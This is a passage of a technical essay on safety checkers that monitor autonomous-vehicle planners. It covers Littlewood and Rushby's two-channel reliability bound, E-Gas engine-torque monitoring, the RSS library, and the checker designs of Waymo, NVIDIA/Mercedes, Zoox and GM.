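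Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activations. The classifiers mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but often became unreliable after further training. A checker that reads only the planner's path avoids this problem, though it still faces a new mix of errors when the planner is retrained.

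*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. It suggests testing a new version before giving it full authority, for instance in a shadow deployment, where the new planner would propose paths that the car does not follow. Developers could then count how many of these paths the checker rejects, but that count would not reveal the coverage because it leaves out the unsafe paths that the checker accepts.

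### A checker that may be perfect

Stolz and colleagues' checker restricts every command the controller could propose, so retraining the controller cannot defeat it if the checker's model of the vehicle is right. More generally, a checker that never misses an unsafe output has a coverage of 1 with any doer. Nobody can be certain of having built such a checker, but *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) shows how to use the probability that a checker is perfect.

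The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so its developers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands (situations in which the system must act). A much simpler, hard-wired secondary system could also shut down the reactor, and it seemed conceivable to claim that this system was perfect.

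Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does. Then

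P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is normally a mistake, because a demand that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other. This problem does not apply to the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that its design contains a fault, because imperfection is a fixed property of the design. A failure of the complex channel on a foggy evening does not change that probability.

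With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Both figures are uncertain, and an assessor who sees the complex channel fail may suspect that the developers misunderstood requirements common to both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for common causes. Their example uses 10⁻⁵, in line with British nuclear industry practice, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing p_A or p_B further would then help very little.

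A monitor on a continuously operating system has a similar bound, with the doer's failure rate in place of p_A. For the planner that errs once per 1,000 hours, a p_B of 10⁻² gives 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, a thousand times the target. Meeting the target would require a p_B of 10⁻⁵, but Littlewood and Rushby consider only values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Even with a p_B of 10⁻⁴ and no common causes, the planner would have to err no more than once per 10,000 hours. Its developers would need about 30,000 error-free hours to show this with 95% confidence.

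The bound's advantage is that it still holds after the planner is retrained. Developers must measure the new planner's error rate, but p_B stays the same because the checker has not changed. It doesn't matter which mistakes the new planner makes, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect checker misses all of them.

But the bound is an average over the two possibilities. If the assessors are right about p_B = 10⁻², there is a 99% chance that the checker prevents every accident and a 1% chance that it is flawed and might prevent none. Every car in the fleet has the same checker, so they would all share the flaw. A regulator might reasonably worry more about that case than the average suggests.

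### Simplicity and the meaning of "perfect"

A single fault disproves a claim of perfection, though not necessarily a claim of reliability. Littlewood and Rushby require developers to replace the simple channel entirely if final testing or verification reveals a fault in it. A claim of perfection is therefore plausible only for a design small enough to analyse completely, preferably with a formal proof. A checker that depends on a neural network with a known error rate is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection, p_B, is 1 and the bound equals the planner's own error rate. Such a checker may still prevent many accidents, but the bound does not include that benefit.

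Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures in operation, regardless of the written requirements. A proof that the software meets its specification therefore does not establish perfection, since the specification may be incomplete or wrong. They illustrate the difference with two in-flight incidents.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel control computer in charge had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. The fault lay in the requirements for deciding which computers were healthy.

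In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and losing the displays made a dangerous situation worse.

Littlewood and Rushby also recognise a limit to what perfection can cover. A monitor responds to a measured quantity that stands for a real event, and how well it does so varies from one situation to another. They therefore treat this as a matter of reliability. In a car, the checker's rules might be perfect while its sensors miss one in 1,000 of the road users whom the planner is about to hit. With one unsafe path per 1,000 hours, this alone would cause

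10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour,

a hundred times the target. The one in 1,000 also depends on which road users the planner is about to hit, so developers would have to measure it again after retraining.

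## Do real checkers stay simple?

Unless a checker is much simpler than the doer, it doesn't save work, and a claim that it is probably perfect isn't credible. Carmakers have kept one kind of engine-control checker small since the 1990s. The checkers that robotaxi and car companies described in 2025 and 2026 appear to be much larger. Two of them use machine learning, and a third seems to be a complete driving system.

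### Why checking should be easier than driving

A planner has to find a good path, whereas a checker only has to test one. Suppose that a planner chooses among five accelerations and five steering angles every half second, for five seconds ahead. With 25 options at each of ten steps, it has

25¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ possible paths.

A planner can't try every possible path, so it needs shortcuts, and these make it complicated. The checker receives one finished path. If there are 20 road users nearby and it compares the car's position with theirs at ten moments, that takes 200 comparisons. It can also ignore anything that affects only travel time or comfort.

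Jackson and colleagues' 32-line LiDAR checker shows how far this can go.

The 200 comparisons, however, can start only after another component has found the 20 road users and predicted where each will go. If each might carry on, brake or turn, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of behaviour. A checker that tests each road user separately has only 60 movements to consider. But it then guards against some movements that other traffic makes impossible, such as a turn into a gap that another car already fills, so it will reject some safe paths.

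### The price of a simple rule

Simple checkers tend to have low permissiveness, the share of truly safe paths that a checker accepts. Even a small loss of permissiveness is noticeable on the road. A planner that proposes ten paths a second proposes 36,000 an hour. If the checker wrongly rejects one safe path in 1,000, and each rejection causes a separate intervention, it intervenes needlessly 36 times an hour. To intervene needlessly only once in 100 hours, it can wrongly reject at most one safe path in 3.6 million.

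The narrow alley from *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* shows what an improvement costs. The developers could replace the fixed margin of half a metre with a calculated one. Suppose that the car knows its position to within 0.10 m and its steering keeps it within 0.08 m of the path. If the car is 5 m long and points 2° away from the path, its corners stick out by another

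2.5 × sin 2° ≈ 0.09 m.

The total is 0.27 m, and the alley leaves 0.30 m on each side, so the car may enter. The checker now needs the car's heading and limits on three kinds of error, and the developers have to justify each limit at ASIL D.

A margin of 0.27 m is acceptable next to a brick wall but not next to a person. The developers therefore need a second exception, with a small margin for walls and a large one for people. The checker then has to tell walls from people, which usually takes a neural network. A parked car in the alley calls for a third exception, because a small margin is safe only until somebody opens a door. To allow for the door without stopping for every parked car, the checker has to predict what the people inside will do.

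Exceptions also interact. A rule that ignores snowflakes might cancel one that protects people, and ten true-or-false conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Developers have to verify all of this to high integrity, so a more permissive checker brings more of the design work under that requirement. The checker ends up with most of the doer's perception and prediction if they keep adding exceptions, but without any exceptions the car brakes needlessly in traffic, which will eventually lead someone to propose a command override.

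### What to count

It makes sense to measure a checker's simplicity by counting parameters as well as lines of code, because a short program can run a neural network with millions of parameters. The count includes both the parameters engineers choose and those set by training. It also helps to know whether the checker has its own sensors, tracks objects, predicts their movements, needs a map, plans its own paths, or contains learned parts.

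Giving a checker its own sensors makes it more complicated but also more independent, so a higher component count isn't always worse. The count should include everything the checker relies on, even if another team supplies it. Otherwise, developers could make any checker look small by moving its perception into a separate component, even though that component would still inherit ASIL D.

### Engine control

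In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and controls the engine, so a software error could make the car accelerate on its own. Carmakers guard against this with a three-level monitoring concept called E-Gas. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) reports that drive-by-wire systems have used E-Gas since the 1990s, and describes its safety requirements as the state of the art for other automotive applications too.

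- Level 1 is the doer. It works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants and controls the engine to produce it.
- Level 2 is the checker. It separately calculates the highest permissible torque from the pedal position and engine speed, estimates the torque that the engine is producing, and compares the two.
- Level 3 checks the computer itself. A separate chip runs challenge-response tests on the main processor, and shuts off the engine's actuators if the processor fails them.

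Suppose that the driver presses the pedal a fifth of the way down. Level 2 looks up a permissible torque of 60 Nm and adds a tolerance of 25 Nm. A fault in Level 1 then makes the engine produce 180 Nm. Level 2 estimates this from the amount of fuel injected, waits 0.3 s to rule out a glitch, and cuts the fuel. In a car of 1,600 kg, with an overall gear ratio of 8 and wheels of 0.3 m radius, the extra 120 Nm adds an acceleration of

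120 × 8 / (0.3 × 1,600) = 2 m/s².

The car gains about 0.6 m/s (2 km/h) before the engine stops pushing it.

Level 2 can stay small because torque is a single physical quantity that the computer can estimate from a few measurements. It only has to check whether the torque is too high, not work out how to run the engine smoothly or cleanly. The safe response is always to cut the torque, which takes no planning and leaves the driver able to steer and brake. The tolerance can also be wide, because a driver who gets 80 Nm instead of 60 Nm eases off the pedal.

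The monitor has still grown over time. Some diesel engines inject fuel late in the cycle to clean the exhaust system, and this fuel adds little torque. A monitor that counted all the fuel would overestimate the torque and cut the engine needlessly, so the monitor also has to check the timing of each injection. Like the calculated margin in the alley, this makes the monitor more permissive and more complicated. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* discusses how a hybrid drive affects the established torque monitor. A hybrid has two sources of torque to add up, and an electric motor can also brake the wheels or turn them backwards, so an upper limit alone is no longer enough.

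However, E-Gas would be of little use against a bad planner. In a driverless car, the planner requests the torque, so Level 2 could confirm that the motor delivers the requested torque, but not that the request was safe. The driver's pedal input gave the monitor an independent reference, and a driverless car needs another one.

### The RSS library

RSS replaces the driver's wishes with a rule about other road users. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, has published an open-source C++ library that does the RSS calculations. The library needs each nearby road user's position and speed relative to the lanes, the layout of the lanes, the right of way at junctions, and values for parameters such as response time and braking. It returns limits on the car's forward and sideways acceleration. It has no sensors, object detector, planner or learned components.

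This makes the library easy to inspect, but most of the difficulty is in its inputs. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if the gap is too small both lengthways and sideways. If a cyclist is riding ahead in the car's lane and the perception system places the cyclist 1.5 m too far to the right, the library may find enough room at the side and require no braking, even though its code has worked as specified. The car needs a second perception system to confirm the cyclist's position, whereas two cheap sensors can confirm the pedal position that Level 2 of E-Gas needs.

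*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes NVIDIA's own rule of this kind. NVIDIA says that the rule follows from one core principle instead of a large set of rules and exceptions, and that developers can add it as a layer to any driving software. The company also claims mathematical proof for the rule's guarantees. The rule separates obstacle avoidance from the rules of the road, which helps keep it small but leaves the doer responsible for red lights and school buses.

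Some researchers try to simplify the perception instead. *Perception simplex* proposes an architecture for obstacle detection and collision avoidance that tolerates faults in learned perception, which it treats as inherently unverifiable. The architecture backs up the neural network with an obstacle detector that engineers can verify. Detecting that something is in the way is much easier than recognising what it is. But such a detector couldn't distinguish the wall from the person in the alley, so the checker would have to use the wide margin for both.

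### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's doer is a large learned model that generates paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". Gravell had presumed in personal technical notes on Waymo's design that the layer was not learned, a natural guess given why engineers build doer/checker pairs.

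According to Waymo, the layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop", but neither post gives its size, error rate or integrity level.

Traffic laws probably explain much of the checker's use of learning. A checker that rejected every path through a red light would be simple, but it would stop the car from obeying a police officer who waves it through. Waymo's example of a difficult scene is an officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Waymo also says it replaced many specialised modules in its driving software with a few large models because the modules became unmaintainable at scale. A checker with a handwritten rule for every traffic law and exception would presumably become unmaintainable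 too.

A learned checker can therefore cover more unsafe cases, but its developers can hardly claim it is perfect, so they would get no credit for it under Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

Waymo doesn't explain whether the validation layer has its own perception. According to its December 2025 account, the driving model produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". It also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo says allow powerful safety checks during driving. If the layer relied only on these outputs, a pedestrian the model missed would also be missing from the check. It is also unclear whether the layer can plan a fallback path, or what it did when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, which they were still doing in January 2026.

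Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the general approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at its operating scale. He is well placed to know, but Waymo also has an interest in the claim. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor the company because of its head start over newer rivals.

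Independent engineers have commented more on learned driving than on the checkers around it. Before Waymo published either account, the journalist Junko Yoshida asked several of them about a possible move to end-to-end AI for her article *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*. Koopman told her that an end-to-end Waymo car would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data carried over would be really suspect. He also wanted a layer in the middle of the system where people could see what was going on. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden said that finding where an end-to-end system had gone wrong becomes nearly impossible. A learned checker could add to this difficulty, because if it approved a bad path, engineers would have two networks to investigate.

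### Two driving systems in a Mercedes

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has a second driving system in place of a checker. NVIDIA, which developed the software, says the car has two stacks, or full sets of driving software: an end-to-end stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. It claims this redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution.

A classical stack is a lot for a checker to contain. As Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, such a stack locates the car on a map, detects and tracks objects, predicts their movements over several seconds, plans a path and controls the car. Despite the name, its modules may use machine learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez also note that engineers may spend years adding rules for rare situations. A stack that only has to drive cautiously for a short time needs fewer of these rules but still needs most of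 the modules.

It is unclear whether the second stack works as a checker. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports on a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software. According to this second-hand account, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which Tariq said was usually the learned one.

A selector that chooses between two paths may not reject an unsafe one. Suppose it scores each path from 0 to 1 for safety and for comfort, and adds the scores. The learned path gets 0.80 for safety and 0.95 for comfort, and the classical path gets 0.95 and 0.70. The learned path wins by 1.75 to 1.65, even if the designers consider any safety score below 0.90 unsafe. A checker has to apply the safety limit first, so that comfort matters only between paths that pass. NVIDIA may well do this, but it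 isn't clear from RoboHorizon's account. The question doesn't arise in Mobileye's three-channel design, because its guardian only judges the primary's output.

RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks run on a single chip, so one hardware failure could stop both. If that happens in the CLA, a driver can take over. Nebot and Berrio Perez list the Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA partnership among those planning supervised driving for 2026.

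The new S-Class will remove that safeguard. Soares says in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the car's architecture is ready for Level 4, at which a car needs no driver within its operational design domain. NVIDIA plans to offer rides in it through Uber. The two stacks again run in parallel, and Soares also describes hardware redundancy, which a driverless version would need. If the classical stack is to justify a QM rating for the learned one, NVIDIA will have to build both the selector and the classical stack, which is a whole driving system, to ASIL D.

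### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has published the clearest description of a separate checker. Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to determine whether the main system's planned path is safe or whether to intervene.

Zoox's job adverts may be better evidence than its safety publications because they describe the work that new engineers will do. According to Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), the Collision Avoidance System processes raw sensor data. It combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" to detect near-collisions along the intended path, within tight limits on computing power. An earlier advert, also titled *Software Engineer*, lists tracking moving road users among the tasks.

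The checker therefore seems to use the same sensors as the doer but interpret the data separately. It could catch a pedestrian whom the doer's neural network missed. Mud on a camera would affect both, although the other sensors might compensate.

Zoox's patents suggest how the checker could avoid planning for itself. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a secondary system that receives both an intended path and a contingency, such as slowing down, from the primary system. In *Perception Collision Avoidance* (2022), the secondary system can also take control when it detects a potential collision or when the primary system has an error. The patents don't show what Zoox's cars do. A checker that could choose only between the doer's two paths would fail the malicious-doer test if the doer could make both dangerous, so the checker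 needs at least one response of its own, such as braking in the lane.

#### What an imminent-collision check misses

A checker that looks for near-collisions can stay fairly small, but it may act too late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* concerns Zoox cars driving at over 40 mph (64 km/h). When another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the Zoox car might wrongly predict that the other car would continue into the lane, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to avoid a collision. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20 m to stop. If the danger becomes apparent only 15 m before impact, even a perfect checker can only reduce the speed of the collision.

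A crash on 17 January 2026 raises the same issue. The driver of a parked car opened a door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi, and the robotaxi hit the door, injuring the driver's hand. Zoox said the robotaxi identified the door and tried to avoid it, but that contact was unavoidable. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* points out that Zoox emphasized how suddenly the door opened. A careful driver might have passed the parked car more slowly or left more room. To require this of a planner, the checker would need the third exception from the alley, a prediction about people in parked cars.

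#### How Zoox argues for safety

Zoox follows ISO 26262 for the vehicle platform, including the sensors, computers and firmware, and assigns ASILs to the platform's safety goals. It names no ASIL for the collision checker and doesn't claim that the checker makes QM sufficient for the doer. For the driving software, it uses simulation and road data to estimate how often the complete system will have collisions, injuries and deaths, and compares the result with human driving. Zoox says it updates the safety case before every safety-relevant software release.

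This approach fits what Terrosi and colleagues found about retraining, because it assesses the doer and checker together. It also removes one reason to keep the checker simple. If the safety argument rests on measured performance, a learned part that prevents more crashes improves the result, even if no one can verify it completely. But the measurements have to support very low accident rates. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox says that 3 million miles of real driving gave it quite high confidence in its predictions. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance alone would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate is below one per million miles. Showing a lower rate depends on the simulations and how well they match real driving.

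Outsiders can't yet judge the result. Axios notes that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions, not an independent certification. The Next Web (2026) considers the separate checker unusual, but notes that Zoox doesn't say what safety figure its fleet currently reaches. Zoox also hasn't published how many crashes the checker prevents. At a conference in June 2026, Koopman called the idea that testing gets you safety a big misunderstanding (James, 2026, *EXPO NEWS*). He wasn't talking about Zoox, but his warning applies here. Zoox does carry out hazard analyses as well as testing, but it gives few details of what they require of the checker.

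### GM's guardrails

GM's design puts less into the checker and more structure into the doer. In *Compound AI* (2026), Pratik Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes a learned system that generates paths, with guardrails that act directly on them. The guardrails deal with physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal calls them analytical, which suggests handwritten rules.

The guardrails can use the tracks and maps that the learned perception network produces, and the path generator uses the same outputs. If the network misses a cyclist, the path generator may plan a path through the cyclist and the guardrails may treat the space as free. Agarwal doesn't mention a separate perception system for the guardrails or a fallback planner.

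Agarwal says that adding guardrails to an end-to-end model improves safety, but that validation and safety assurance remain difficult. He proposes making the doer easier to inspect by giving it readable outputs that engineers can test separately. This should help them find errors, but they then have to examine the doer instead of relying on the checker. He claims that the design offers a "certifiable story" but gives no integrity level.

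GM also wants to base all its products on one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. This makes sense for development costs, but the same guardrails would have very different jobs, because the driver of an assisted car may notice a cyclist the network has missed, while a driverless car has no such help.

### The designs compared

A blank cell marks something that the developers have not described in the documents discussed here.

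| | E-Gas, Level 2 | RSS library | Waymo | NVIDIA, classical stack | Zoox | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Engine torque | Acceleration | Generated paths | Learned stack's path, or offers its own | Planned path | Generated paths |
| Lines of code | | Code is public | | | | |
| Parameters | Look-up tables and tolerances | A small set for each road user | | | | |
| Own sensors | Reads pedal and engine sensors | None | | Redundant sensing claimed | Own processing of the car's sensor data | |
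| Object tracking | None | Needs it as input | | Usual in such a stack | Yes | Can use the doer's |
| Prediction | None | Fixed assumptions | | Usual in such a stack | | |
| Map | None | Needs lane layout as input | | Reportedly no high-definition map | | Can use the doer's |
| Own planner | None | None | | Yes | Patent: back-up path from the doer | |
| Learned parts | None | None | Yes | | Yes | Analytical rules, learned inputs |
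| Integrity level | Depends on the vehicle | | None stated | | None stated for the checker | None stated |

The four companies' checkers can't be ranked by size because none of the companies gives a line count or a number of parameters, the figures an assessor would want first. Only E-Gas is small as a whole system, although its entry looks similar to the RSS library's. A car that uses the RSS library still needs another source for tracking and lane layout.

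### When a checker grows

E-Gas has stayed small under four conditions:

1. Unsafe means exceeding a limit on something that the car can measure directly.
2. The limit comes from a source outside the doer, in this case the driver's foot.
3. One simple response is safe whenever the checker intervenes.
4. A needless intervention does little harm, or a generous tolerance makes it rare.

A driverless car in city traffic meets none of these conditions, and each unmet condition adds a part to the checker, until the checker is a second driving system. With no driver, the checker needs its own view of the road to tell whether the doer's request is safe. Because needless braking is dangerous in traffic, it has to distinguish snow from motorcycles and walls from people. To check for red lights and school buses, it needs a map or a way to read signals, and some understanding of when the usual rule doesn't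 apply. If stopping in the lane is unsafe, it has to plan a path to somewhere safer.

Zoox seems to have gone only part of the way toward a second driving system, with a checker that has separate perception but a narrow task. Waymo has extended its checker's task to traffic law and accepted machine learning in the checker. NVIDIA has built a second driving system and may use it to drive as well as to check.

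Whether the conditions are met depends as much on the vehicle's surroundings as on its engineers. A truck that moves at 3 m/s between two warehouses on a fenced road can stop in about 1.1 m by braking at 4 m/s². Its checker could treat every LiDAR reflection within a few metres as an obstacle and stop the truck. A false alarm would delay the truck by only a few seconds, so the checker would not need to distinguish snowflakes from real obstacles.
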